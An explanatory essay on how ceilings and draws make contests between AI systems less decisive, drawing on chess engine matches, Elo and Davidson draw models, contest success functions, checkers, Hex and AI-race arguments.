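# Draws, ties and ceilings: does competition between AI systems become less decisive near the frontier?

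## What makes a contest decisive, and what a ceiling changes

When two AI systems compete, the one with more resources behind it usually does better, but how much better depends on the contest. Many games, tests and tasks have a ceiling, the best possible result. Nobody can play better than perfectly, for example, or answer more than 100% of the questions correctly. As two rivals approach a ceiling, more of their contests end level and the stronger side's winning margin shrinks, even if that side has far more compute (the computation used to train or run a system). A level result is called a draw in a game and a tie in a comparison of AI models. Ceilings matter to the economics of AI development because they affect the return on outspending a rival.

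Chess programs give a plain example. In *SMP SF Formula*, a discussion on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, Bicknell (2021) reported a 66-game match between two copies of Stockfish 14.1, then among the strongest chess programs. One copy ran on 60 processor threads, which calculate in parallel, and the other ran on a single thread. The 60-thread copy won six games and drew the other 60.

Poor division of work among threads, which Bicknell raised as a possible explanation, can explain only part of the result. According to *Useful data*, a collection of measurements by Stockfish's developers, an engine on 64 threads needs to search about twice as many positions as an engine on one thread to play equally well, and the waste shrinks as games get longer. By that estimate, the larger copy still had about thirty times as much useful computation as its opponent. It was probably the stronger player,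 because it won all six decisive games, and a given side would do that in only one of 64 such matches between equals. But six decisive games are far too few to show how much stronger it was.

### Scores, odds and ratings

A win in chess is worth one point and a draw half a point, so a player's expected score per game is the chance of winning plus half the chance of a draw. In Bicknell's match, the draw rate was 91%, and the 60-thread copy scored 36 points out of 66, or 54.5%.

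Win-to-loss odds are the stronger side's wins divided by its losses, ignoring draws. They can look very different from the expected score. Stockfish's documentation gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, which it describes as a convincing win that produces only a small rating gap. The winner scores 19 + 39.5 = 58.5 points out of 100, but its win-to-loss odds are 9.5 to 1.

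The rating gap in question is an Elo difference, after the physicist Arpad Elo, whose system chess federations adopted. If E is the expected score and D the difference between two players' ratings, then

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), or equivalently D = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E)).

Equal ratings give each player an expected score of one half. A gap of 200 points gives the higher-rated player 0.76, which *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) uses as a cut-off for reasonably even games. A gap of 400 points gives 10/11, or odds of 10 to 1 in a game without draws. Elo called the expected score "winning expectancy", as *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) notes. That name is misleading for a game with many draws, where a player with an expected score of 58.5% may win only 19% of the time.

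In the documentation's example the formula gives a difference of 60 points. With the same odds of 9.5 to 1 and no draws at all, it would give 391. A short identity connects the two figures. Call the share of wins minus the share of losses the margin. Then

margin = (1 − draw rate) × (odds − 1) / (odds + 1),

and the expected score is one half plus half the margin. In the example the margin is 0.21 × 8.5/10.5 = 0.17. Suppose now that both engines improve until 90% of their games are draws, while the odds stay at 9.5 to 1. The margin falls to 0.08 and the Elo difference to 28 points, although the stronger engine still wins more than nine decisive games in ten. Whether the odds really do stay put as draws multiply is an empirical matter, though a common family of statistical models, Glickman points out, builds in the assumption that they do not depend on the chance of a draw.

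### From spending to winning

None of these quantities says anything about what the two sides paid for their strength. Economists make that connection with a contest success function, a formula that gives each rival's chance of winning from what each has spent. The simplest version goes back to Gordon Tullock's work on lobbying. If one side spends x and the other y, the first side wins with probability

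x^m / (x^m + y^m).

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, wrote the same rule in terms of odds, with the ratio of the two sides' chances of winning equal to the ratio of their spending raised to the power m. The power m is the decisiveness exponent. Its other names in economics include "discrimination parameter" (Yu, 2025, *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*) and "decisiveness parameter" (Hirshleifer, 1995, *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*). The table shows how m affects a contest that must have a winner.

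| Exponent m | Odds for a side that spends twice as much | Its chance of winning | Chance of winning with ten times the spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.07 to 1 | 52% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 to 1 | 59% | 76% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 91% |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% | 99.9% |

As m approaches zero, the contest turns into a lottery in which spending doesn't affect the odds. As m grows without limit, the side that spends more always wins, however small its lead. In *Contest functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013) identify this extreme with the all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays and only the highest bidder gets the prize.

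The exponent also determines how much a little extra spending helps. Between equal rivals, spending 1% more raises the chance of winning by about m/4 percentage points, so the gain is thirty times as large at m = 3 as at m = 0.1. If m is 1 or less, each extra unit of spending adds less than the one before it. If m is above 1, Hirshleifer showed, returns rise at first and then fall. At m = 3 they rise until the trailing side spends 79% of what its rival spends, which gives it a one-in-three chance of winning. When the exponent is high, extra spending therefore helps a side that lags far behind very little, but helps one that has nearly caught up a great deal.

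Together, the two formulas imply that when there are no draws, a tenfold spending advantage is worth 400 × m Elo points, and each doubling is worth about 120 × m.

When a contest includes draws, the exponent depends on which measure of success is used. If the winner of the earlier match, with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, had ten times its rival's compute, the win-to-loss odds would imply an exponent of 0.98. The expected score, treated as if it were a chance of winning, would imply 0.15. The same hundred games can therefore look like a contest in which resources matter a good deal or like something close to a lottery. The decisiveness exponent below always refers to win-to-loss odds.

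Tullock's rule has the odd consequence that a side that makes no effort loses everything to a rival that makes the slightest effort. Hirshleifer therefore proposed an alternative in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts, not their ratio. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a curve of this kind for a race between a frontrunner and a laggard. When neither side is racing, the frontrunner's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is the degree of technological uncertainty. A lead equal to σ gives it a 73% chance; if uncertainty triples, the same lead gives it 58%. Jia and colleagues observe that taking logarithms converts one kind of rule into the other. So if capability rises with the logarithm of compute, a rule based on differences in capability also depends on the ratio of the two sides' compute.

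### Why contests end level

A level result can come about in four ways, and only some of them involve a ceiling on what the competitors can do.

The game itself may be a draw under good play. In noughts and crosses, for example, an adult who knows the game can always draw, even against a supercomputer. A stronger player can win such a game only if the opponent makes a losing mistake, so extra strength stops producing wins once the weaker player no longer makes such mistakes. Chess appears to be a game of this type, and top engines starting from balanced positions now draw almost all their games.

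A task may be too easy for both competitors. Two systems that take a school arithmetic test separately will both score 100%, and the tie doesn't show which is better at mathematics. Unlike in chess, neither system can hinder the other. To draw a chess game, the weaker player has to withstand whatever the stronger one tries, but to tie on this test, each system only has to answer every question correctly.

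The test may be noisy, or its answer key may contain errors. A system with a 90% chance of getting any given question right will usually score between 84 and 96 on a test of 100 questions, so chance can easily hide a true two-point difference between rivals. If the key is wrong on four of the 100 questions, a system that knows every answer scores 96, which then looks like the highest possible score. A worse system that shares the key's mistakes can even come out ahead.

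Finally, the judge may be unable to see the difference. A reader who compares two legal memos without knowing the law may call them equal when one contains a serious error. Jia and colleagues describe a model of draws that fits this situation, in which the judge estimates each performance imperfectly and declares a draw if the estimated gap falls below some threshold. The threshold depends on the judge, and a more expert judge would have a lower one.

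Only the drawn game and the easy task are ceilings on performance. Noisy measures and judges who miss differences in quality limit what a test can detect, and the competitors may still differ widely in ability. Testers can reduce noise by asking more questions, correct the answer key so that correct answers aren't marked wrong, and replace lay readers with specialists. These fixes can't separate two systems that have both answered everything correctly, or two engines that never lose from a balanced position. Separating those requires harder questions or starting positions that favour one side. If the harder contest is also the one that matters in practice, the ceiling on the easier one doesn't limit the value of being better.

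### Four meanings of "less decisive"

The claim that competition becomes less decisive near the frontier can mean that the expected margin shrinks, so that the stronger side's expected score moves towards one half. It can also mean that the stronger side's win-to-loss odds get worse. The identity above shows that the first can happen without the second, because draws become more common.

A third meaning of "less decisive" is that a result takes longer to arrive. If rivals replay a contest until somebody wins, and the chances stay the same each time, the average number of contests is 1 divided by the share that are decisive. That is just under five at a draw rate of 79%, and eleven at the 91% of Bicknell's match. Draws don't change the favourite's chance of winning the first decisive game, which depends only on the win-to-loss odds and is 90% at 9.5 to 1. If one exceptional success would settle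 a rivalry, draws delay the outcome but do little to protect the weaker side.

The last meaning of "decisive" concerns how much more the winner gets than the loser. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* a side that wins safely receives 1 and a side that loses safely receives 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. The loser gets nothing if W is 1, but gets 90% of what the winner does if W is 0.1. In that second case, winning makes very little difference, even if the stronger side is nearly certain to win.

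### What would count as a draw in an AI race

In a race between AI developers or between states, the natural equivalent of a draw is an outcome in which neither side gains a lasting advantage. The rivals need not be equally capable. One may lead throughout without making its lead permanent, just as a chess player may have the better position for fifty moves and still draw.

A clear win is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how the leader could make this advantage permanent by using threats or military force to stop all other AI programs. An article in the national-security publication Lawfare similarly holds that a lasting victory would require permanently disabling the competitor. Short of that, it expects the United States and China to compete indefinitely,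 with little reward for a temporary lead because AI techniques are easy to copy. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, also holds that neither country can achieve true dominance.

The outcome then depends largely on how far behind the second-placed side is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might well give its owner a decisive advantage over a rival with today's systems, but none over a rival whose systems are only slightly behind. On this view, a race in which the follower stays close would tend towards a draw however powerful the technology became.

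Contests also differ in what the rivals receive in a draw. In chess, each player gets half a point. In the contest functions with draws that Jia and colleagues describe, neither side gets the prize. AI companies that stay level look more like the chess players, since both go on selling their products, and some models of technology races drop the single prize altogether. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each of two firms earns a continuous stream of profit that rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The leading example uses a contest success function to set each firm's share of the prize rather than its chance of winning, so two equal firms take half each. A disaster in the model can also leave the firms level, though this isn't a draw in the sense used here. It permanently ends both firms' profits, and it becomes more likely as they push the technology further.

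## How stronger play turns wins into draws in chess

World championship chess matches have become less decisive as play has improved. Three-quarters of the 20 games had a winner in the 1886 match that made Wilhelm Steinitz the first world champion, compared with fewer than a quarter of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five championship matches. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), which makes the comparison, attributes the change to skill rather than style, because modern players make far fewer mistakes. Steinitz himself wrote that experts already agreed that a game should end in a draw if both sides play properly.

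### Mistakes and the border between a draw and a loss

Perfect play by both sides from a given chess position always leads to the same result, whether a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Nobody has proved what that result is for the starting position, but strong evidence suggests it is a draw. If so, a player can lose only by making a move that turns a drawn position into a lost one.

Strong players usually lose drawn positions through a series of small concessions rather than a single gross blunder. A player might accept a weak pawn, then leave a knight on a poor square, and then face a position in which only one or two moves still draw. With perfect play the game would still be a draw after each early concession, but each makes the position harder to defend, and after enough of them the next mistake loses the game.

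Engines estimate how near a position is to that border. Stockfish once measured its evaluation in pawns, but its developers have since tied it to the results of fast games between two equal copies of the engine. At 0.0, both sides have the same chance of winning, and the game is almost certain to be a draw. At 1.0, the side that is ahead wins half the time. A player can therefore be somewhat behind and still be more likely to draw than to lose. The developers expect the draw rate at 0.0 to gradually get closer to 100% as the engine improves.

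An example with invented numbers illustrates how steep the effect can be. Suppose a game's evaluation starts at 0.0, every mistake moves it in the opponent's favour, and a side wins if it finishes more than 1.0 ahead. The slightly better player finishes 0.2 ahead on average, but the margin varies between games along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8. That player then wins 16% of the games, loses 7% and draws 77%.

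If both players' mistakes become half as large, the average lead falls to 0.1 and the standard deviation to 0.4, while the border stays at 1.0. The better player now wins 1.2% of the games, loses 0.3% and draws 98.5%. The weaker player's mistakes are still larger by the same proportion, but they rarely add up to a loss.

### Master games and engine matches

Glickman looked for this pattern in 19,453 games between human masters from 1995 to 2007. The games came from Chess Informant, a series of bulletins that prints games from international tournaments, and he kept only those between players rated within 200 points of each other. About 39% were draws.

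Players with similar ratings draw more often whatever their level, so Glickman had to separate the players' level from the gap between them. He fitted a model in which the odds of a draw depended on the rating gap and, separately, on the average of the two ratings. For a given gap, draws became more common as the average rose, most clearly among higher-rated players. He suggests that stronger players make fewer mistakes and are better at neutralising each other's plans. He then built a formula in which the chance of a draw grows with the players' average strength.

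Human games alone can't settle whether stronger play leads to more draws, because players may agree to a draw whenever they like. A professional may want to stop early to protect a tournament lead or rest before the next round, regardless of the position on the board.

Those reasons don't apply to engines, and in 2021 a computer-chess hobbyist used engines for a more controlled test. Each engine played a copy of itself that had more time per move, so the two sides differed only in computation. Each game started from a balanced opening and ran on one processor core. In the main series, one copy had twice as much time as the other, from one second a move against two up to eight against sixteen. The full project, which included 11 engines and several larger time ratios, ran 35,750 games and took about 12 days on 20 cores.

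The table gives results for five of the engines. Each cell shows the Elo gain from the extra time, followed by the draw rate.

| Engine and approximate rating | 1 second against 2 | 2 against 4 | 4 against 8 | 8 against 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 (3,700) | 38, 84% | 35, 83% | 15, 88% | 24, 89% |
| Komodo Dragon 2.5 (3,650) | 52, 76% | 43, 80% | 35, 81% | 24, 92% |
| Stockfish 11 (3,500) | 88, 65% | 81, 70% | 74, 68% | 54, 76% |
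| Clover 2.4 (3,200) | 112, 58% | 98, 57% | 87, 64% | 64, 69% |
| Fruit 2.1 (2,700) | 121, 39% | 114, 38% | 124, 36% | 112, 44% |

Stronger engines drew more and gained less from a doubling of time. Fruit, an older program, gained more than 110 points at every step, while Stockfish 14 gained fewer than 40 each time. Giving both copies of an engine more time had the same effect. All 11 engines drew more often and gained fewer points at eight seconds against sixteen than at one against two.

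That agreement is more convincing than any single row, because the matches were small. Stockfish 14's last step was measured over about 250 games, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 38 points, and the apparent recovery from 15 to 24 isn't evidence of a real one. The rise in draws also accounts arithmetically for part of the fall in Elo gains.

In some of the side matches, one copy of Stockfish 14 had four times as much thinking time as the other. The copy with more time scored 59.9% with four seconds against one, 56.6% with eight against two, and 54.6% with sixteen against four. The same relative advantage in computation raised the score less as both sides came closer to playing without error.

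The engines still fell short of perfect play. At one second a move, Stockfish 14 scored only a third of the points against a copy with sixteen times as long, so it was still making losing mistakes. Many games were also still decisive when engines searched well beyond 14 half-moves ahead (a half-move is one turn by one player), the depth at which some people in the 1990s had expected every game to be a draw. On a rating list that the hobbyist also consulted, Stockfish 14 searched about 29 half-moves ahead on one core and drew 39% of its games. On 20 cores it searched 37 ahead and drew 61%. Draw rates on that list rose with the extra cores for all seven engines in the comparison.

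### Correspondence chess

Slower games and better hardware eliminate most of the remaining wins between strong engines. Stockfish's documentation puts the draw rate between top engines of similar strength at close to 100% from the starting position or any balanced opening, especially in longer games on powerful machines.

This trend has gone further in correspondence chess, where players have days or weeks for each move and the rules of the International Correspondence Chess Federation allow them to use engines. Before engines were strong, the best players won often. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses. Jon Edwards won a North American event in 1996 with nine more wins than losses, but when he later checked his games from that period with modern engines, he found serious errors in almost all of them. By the time he described these changes in *Artificial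 intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), strong tournaments regularly finished without a single win.

Edwards became the 32nd world correspondence chess champion with two wins and 14 draws. According to The Spectator, he won one game because his opponent apparently made a clerical error when entering a move, and the other against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Apart from that error and the forfeits, the final produced one decisive game in about 120.

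No game in the next final was won through play. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, records 126 draws and ten wins, and all ten of the wins came from the sudden death of one player, the former world champion Aleksandr Dronov. Ten players shared the title. The 17 players each met all the others once, so the remaining six must already have drawn with Dronov, and this was the only difference between them and the champions. As ordinary mistakes disappear, chance events like this account for a growing share of decisive results.

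Extra effort has not changed this much. The Spectator reports that Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win a single game and failed. In his own account of a game against Sergey Osipov, he says he spent dozens of moves on a plan to force Black's pawns forward one square at a time. He believed he could complete it, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which allows the opponent to claim a draw. He tried something quicker, and the game was drawn on move 119.

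Extra hardware doesn't seem to have helped either. In a TalkChess discussion titled *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, Uski (2023) wrote during the event that one finalist evidently had a machine with 256 processor threads. If so, its owner won no games with it, because all 120 games between players other than Dronov were draws. But nobody recorded what hardware the other finalists used, and they could all run the same free engines. These tournaments are therefore better evidence of what happens between players of nearly equal strength than of how much a large advantage in computation helps.

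The federation's officials and players have looked for ways to tell the competitors apart. In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) puts the draw rate in many correspondence tournaments at around 98%. He describes a trial of a new scoring system, devised by Venceslav Rutar, in a 78-game event that began in November 2025. A win earns five points. A draw earns three points for the side with more material left on the board and one for the other, or two each if material is level. One reader objected that the player with less material sometimes has the better position, and that players will stop sacrificing pieces if having less material lowers their score for a draw. The system would certainly produce more varied scores, but partly by rewarding a material advantage in drawn games, which ordinary chess does not do.

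### Unbalanced openings

Organisers of engine tournaments have kept the ordinary scoring but changed the starting positions. In the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, the best-known contest between engines, a specialist chooses a set of openings that favour one side. The engines play each opening twice, swapping colours, so each gets the advantage once. If the favoured side wins both games, or both are draws, the pair is level. An engine wins the pair if it wins with the advantage and draws without it.

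The engines have little control over how the games start. *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) reports that both games of every pair in that season's final followed the same opening variation. In 40% of the pairs, the two games diverged within one move of the end of the prepared opening. In one pair, the engines repeated each other's play for another 21 half-moves.

The method works because the game begins close to the border between a draw and a win. If White can only just win the starting position, or Black can only just hold it, a small extra mistake changes the result, whereas a game from a balanced position would still be a draw. The table extends the invented example from earlier. It shows the more accurate pair of players, who drew almost all their games from a balanced start, playing pairs of games from different starting positions.

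| White's lead at the start | Games drawn | Pairs that end level | Pairs won by the stronger side | Pairs won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 98.5% | 97% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 48% | 36% | 16% |
| 2.0 | 0.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% | 0.3% |

Starting at the border raises the stronger side's expected score from 50.5% to 55%, although neither player's strength has changed. When the opening is too lopsided, as in the last row, hardly any games are draws, but whoever has White wins, so the pairs are tied again.

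In a report on the championship's season 23, the African Chess Confederation explains that engines had improved so much that only heavily biased openings could separate them, but that the bias is sometimes so great that each engine wins when it plays the favoured side. That season's final began with such an opening. In season 18, the openings were more biased than usual, and an unusually large number of pairs ended with two wins for White.

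The effect of the openings is easier to see within a single final, where the openings change but the engines stay much the same. The finalists in seasons 19 and 20 were Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a large neural network. *The TCEC19 Computer Chess Superfinal* reports that in season 19 the scores were still level at game 51, and that Stockfish then pulled away as the openings became more unbalanced, winning 18 games to Leela's nine. Stockfish was better at turning superior positions into wins.

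Season 20 went much the same way. Sadler recounts in *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal* that each engine won five of the first 70 games. Stockfish then won nine of the last 30 and lost three, so the share of decisive games rose from one in seven to two in five. Twelve decisive games is a small sample, and if the engines were equal, one or the other would win at least nine of the twelve in about 15% of such matches. But Sadler had already noticed in the previous season that Stockfish was much better at defending unbalanced openings, a skill that makes little difference in a match played from quiet, level positions.

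By choosing the openings, the organisers largely determine the draw rate. The next table shows eight finals of 100 games each, with figures from Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Stockfish won all eight finals.

| Season and date of final | Opponent | Stockfish's wins | Draws | Stockfish's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (2018–19) | Leela | 10 | 81 | 9 |
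| 18 (2020) | Leela | 23 | 61 | 16 |
| 20 (2020–21) | Leela | 14 | 78 | 8 |
| 23 (2022) | Leela | 27 | 63 | 10 |
| 25 (2023) | Leela | 27 | 50 | 23 |
| 27 (2024–25) | Leela | 35 | 47 | 18 |
| 28 (2025) | Leela | 36 | 43 | 21 |
| 29 (2026) | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 |

The draw rate fell from 81% to 36% in seven years even though the engines improved a great deal, so it is not a good measure of their skill. Even the earlier rise, from 61% in season 18 to 73% in season 19 and 78% in season 20, reflects the openings more than the play. The opponents also changed. Reckless, the finalist in season 29, was a newcomer that had displaced Leela.

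These matches have many decisive games but aren't one-sided. In season 29, 64 games had a winner, but Stockfish finished only 18 wins ahead and scored 59 points out of 100. Not every win comes from better chess. In season 28, according to *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025), Leela lost one drawn position because it ran out of time, probably through a programming error.

Progress between engine versions is still measurable when games start from suitable openings. According to its release announcement, Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 Elo points over version 17 and won four times as many game pairs as it lost. Stockfish 19 followed in 2026, and its announcement reports a gain of up to 44 points over version 18, with more than three times as many pairs won as lost. Engines have therefore kept improving even though a draw is nearly certain from a balanced start. The improvement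 would be hard to notice, however, if two successive versions only played each other from the normal starting position.

### Checkers and Hex

The ceiling in chess is inferred from results, but in checkers (the 8×8 game, also called draughts) it has been proven. In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that neither side can force a win from the starting position, completing work that began in 1989. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. They first computed the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, working backwards from finished games. Then they searched forward from the start until they had shown that each side could always reach a position where it had at least a draw.

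A program that follows the proof can never lose from the starting position, no matter how much computing power its opponent has. Two such programs will always draw against each other, though one may beat fallible players more often because it sets better traps.

Draws were a problem in checkers long before anyone solved the game. When Marion Tinsley, the human world champion, played Schaeffer's program Chinook in 1992, he won four games, lost two and drew 33. Tournament organisers had already adopted a remedy like the one that chess engine tournaments use now. They picked the first three moves at random from an approved list, which kept players from choosing the safest lines, and had them play each opening from both sides.

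Hex has a ceiling but no draws. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect their own pair of opposite edges with an unbroken chain. When the board is full, exactly one player has such a chain, so someone must win. With perfect play, the first player wins.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how playing strength in Hex depends on compute. He trained programs in the style of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learn by playing against themselves, on boards from three to nine cells across. On each board, programs with very little training played no better than chance. Beyond a certain point, strength rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training compute, then levelled off at perfect play.

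Compute was quite decisive on the rising part of the curve. Jones says that a program with twice its opponent's compute wins roughly two-thirds of the games, which corresponds to a decisiveness exponent of about 1. The slope of 500 points implies a slightly higher exponent, 1.25. Once both programs play perfectly, extra compute doesn't help. Each program wins the games in which it moves first, so a pair of games with the order reversed ends in a 1-1 tie, as happens when a chess opening is too lopsided.

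How this looks in the statistics depends on whether games are counted singly or in pairs. Single games of Hex are never drawn, however strong the players, so the ceiling appears as win-to-loss odds that fall to 1 to 1. When the same games are counted in pairs, nearly all the results are ties. A low draw rate therefore does not show that a contest is far from its ceiling.

The compute needed to reach the ceiling of perfect play rose about sevenfold with each additional row and column on the board. Two programs that had both mastered a small board split their games there evenly, regardless of any difference in compute, but could differ greatly in strength on a larger one.

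## What draws do to ratings and to the odds of winning

The Elo difference between two players depends on how often their games are decisive and on who wins the decisive games. Statisticians separate these two quantities by giving draws their own parameter, as in a commonly used model from 1970.

### Davidson's model of draws

The model builds on a 1952 model by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry for contests that always have a winner. Each player's strength is a positive number, and the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. A player of strength 3 therefore beats a player of strength 1 in three games out of four. Elo ratings put the same strengths on a logarithmic scale, with 400 points for each factor of ten.

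In 1970 the statistician R. R. Davidson added draws. If two players have strengths a and b, then wins for the first player, draws, and wins for the second occur in the proportions

a : ν√(ab) : b.

Dividing each term by the sum of all three gives the probabilities. The draw parameter ν sets how common draws are. Between equal players the draw rate is ν / (2 + ν), so no games are drawn when ν is 0, a third are when it is 1, and 91% are when it is 20. Draws become rarer as the gap in strength grows, because √(ab) then falls further below the average of a and b.

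The first player's win-to-loss odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, are a/b whatever the value of ν. A higher draw parameter turns the same proportion of wins as of losses into draws, so the ratio between them stays the same. This property comes from choice theory, where an axiom holds that the odds of picking one option over another don't depend on what else is available.

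The table applies the model to a player who is 5.2 times as strong as the opponent.

| Draw parameter | Stronger side wins | Draws | Weaker side wins | Expected score | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.9% | 0% | 16.1% | 83.9% | 286 |
| 1 | 61.3% | 26.9% | 11.8% | 74.8% | 189 |
| 2 | 48.3% | 42.4% | 9.3% | 69.5% | 143 |
| 20 | 10.0% | 88.0% | 1.9% | 54.1% | 28 |

The win-to-loss odds are 5.2 to 1 in every row, but the Elo difference falls from 189 points to 28 as the parameter rises from 1 to 20. When scores are this close to 50%, the Elo difference is roughly 347 times the margin (the share of wins minus the share of losses), so halving the share of decisive games again, from 12% to 6%, would halve the difference to 14 points.

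Elo's chess rating system has no draw parameter and counts a draw as half a win. In *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019) showed that this is equivalent to using Davidson's model with ν fixed at 2, which assumes that equal players draw half their games. They tested this on ten seasons of English Premier League football, where about a quarter of games were drawn, which corresponds to a ν of 0.7. Forecasts that used a ν of 2 were poor. But the ordinary Elo ratings did almost as well as the alternatives when a lower ν was used to turn them into forecasts, so the assumption had done little harm to the ratings themselves. Chess engines draw more often than the assumption implies, and a draw rate of 90% between equals corresponds to a ν of 18.

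In a rival model, which Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, the odds of winning rather than losing shift toward the stronger side as draws become more common. A game is a draw unless one side outperforms the other by more than some threshold. Raising the threshold removes a larger share of the weaker side's wins than of the stronger side's, because the weaker side needs a bigger upset to win.

The formula in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (Edwards, 2025) implies that, at a fixed strength ratio of 5.2, the win-to-loss odds are 9.8:1 when 27% of games are draws and 24:1 when 88% are. The Elo difference still falls, from 238 points to 38. In the earlier invented chess example, where a side had to finish more than 1.0 ahead to win, the better player's odds also rose, from 2.4:1 to 4.1:1, when both players' mistakes halved.

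### Draws that grow with strength

In Davidson's model the draw parameter is the same for two beginners as for two grandmasters. Glickman's extension lets it depend on the average strength of the pair:

ν = exp(β₀ + β₁ × average strength),

where strength is on a logarithmic scale and one unit equals about 174 rating points. If β₁ is zero, the formula reduces to Davidson's. If β₁ is positive, a stronger pair draws more often than a weaker pair with the same gap between them. The win-to-loss odds still depend only on the gap, apart from an allowance for having the white pieces. Two players who improve together therefore keep the same odds while their Elo difference shrinks.

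Glickman estimated the parameters from 24,888 games played at the annual US Chess Open between 2006 and 2019. The tournament suits this purpose because its players vary widely in strength and usually play about eight games each. His estimate of β₁ was 0.12, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.14. Versions of the model that let the chance of a draw vary with strength fitted much better than the corresponding versions that didn't.

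Draws become moderately more common as players get stronger. Setting aside White's advantage, the estimates imply that two players rated 1,500 draw 24% of their games, compared with 28% for two rated about 1,850 and 34% for two rated about 2,200. Glickman's paper gives 49% for the 1,850 pair, but this appears to be a mistake, because the calculation raises the draw term to reflect the players' strength but leaves the win and loss terms at their values for average players.

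Extending the formula to engines rated 3,700 would give a draw rate of 59%. Stockfish 14, which has roughly that rating, drew between 83% and 89% of its games against a copy of itself that had twice as much time. Human and engine ratings aren't on quite the same scale, but a gap this large suggests that the draw rate rises faster with strength near the ceiling than among tournament players. Glickman acknowledges that a straight-line relationship between draws and strength may be too simple, and suggests using a flexible curve instead.

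### Stockfish 17 against Stockfish 14

Engine matches can show how draws affect the odds of winning in practice. Stockfish's developers tested version 17, released in September 2024, against version 14, released in July 2021. Each match had 35,840 pairs of games, and in each pair the engines played the same opening twice with colours reversed.

In the fast games, Stockfish 17 had ten seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move, and in the slow games six times as much. Stockfish 14 had the same time as Stockfish 17 in one match at each speed, and four, six and eight times as much in the others.

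With equal time and balanced openings, Stockfish 17's Elo lead was 108 points in the fast games and 72 in the slow ones. Judged by Elo alone, more thinking time had closed a third of the gap. The results by pair look very different:

| Result of the pair for Stockfish 17 | Fast games | Slow games |
|---|---|---|
| Won 2–0 | 3,139 | 1,196 |
| Won 1½–½ | 16,012 | 12,279 |
| Level 1–1 | 16,073 | 22,234 |
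| Lost ½–1½ | 610 | 131 |
| Lost 0–2 | 6 | 0 |

Stockfish 17 won 30% fewer pairs in the slow games and lost 79% fewer. The extra time helped the older engine draw but greatly reduced its chances of winning.

The developers summarise such results with a ratio that gives double weight to a pair in which one engine won both games:

pair odds = (2 × pairs won 2–0 + pairs won 1½–½) / (2 × pairs lost 0–2 + pairs lost ½–1½).

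In the fast games, the ratio of won to lost pairs is 22,290 to 622, or about 36 to 1. In the slow games, it is 14,671 to 131, or about 112 to 1. Because there were only 131 lost pairs in the slow games, the true odds there could plausibly be between about 94 and 133 to 1, but even the lower end is well above the ratio in the fast games.

The formula is closely related to ordinary win-to-loss odds. A pair that ends 2–0 contains two wins and a pair that ends 1½–½ contains one, so the numerator is the number of games Stockfish 17 won and the denominator is the number it lost, leaving out pairs in which each engine won once. Those pairs count as level, as they do in the engine championship.

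The developers then multiply the ratio's base-10 logarithm by 100. They call the result "normalized game pair Elo", shortened here to "pair rating" because its points aren't interchangeable with ordinary Elo points. Each 100-point increase in pair rating multiplies the pair odds by ten. Stockfish 17's lead on this scale rose from 155 points in the fast games to 205 in the slow ones.

### What eight times the compute is worth

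The matches with unequal time measure the value of extra computation directly. The next table compares matches at equal time with matches in which Stockfish 14 had eight times as much time as Stockfish 17. The figures are from Stockfish 17's side, so a negative Elo difference, or odds below 1, means Stockfish 14 did better.

| Openings and speed | Elo, equal time | Elo, 8× time for Stockfish 14 | Fall in Elo | Pair odds, equal time | Pair odds, 8× time for Stockfish 14 | Fall in pair rating |
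|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, fast | 108 | −15 | 123 | 36 to 1 | 0.42 to 1 | 193 |
| Balanced, slow | 72 | 7 | 64 | 112 to 1 | 3.0 to 1 | 157 |
| Unbalanced, fast | 165 | −18 | 183 | 71 to 1 | 0.68 to 1 | 202 |
| Unbalanced, slow | 164 | 46 | 118 | 162 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 | 171 |

From balanced openings, an eightfold advantage in time added 123 Elo points in the fast games but only 64 in the slow ones, a drop of almost half. On the pair scale, the same advantage added 193 points in the fast games and 157 in the slow ones, a drop of 19%. Returns to compute diminished on both scales, but far less on the pair scale. The matches were large enough to rule out chance as the cause of either drop.

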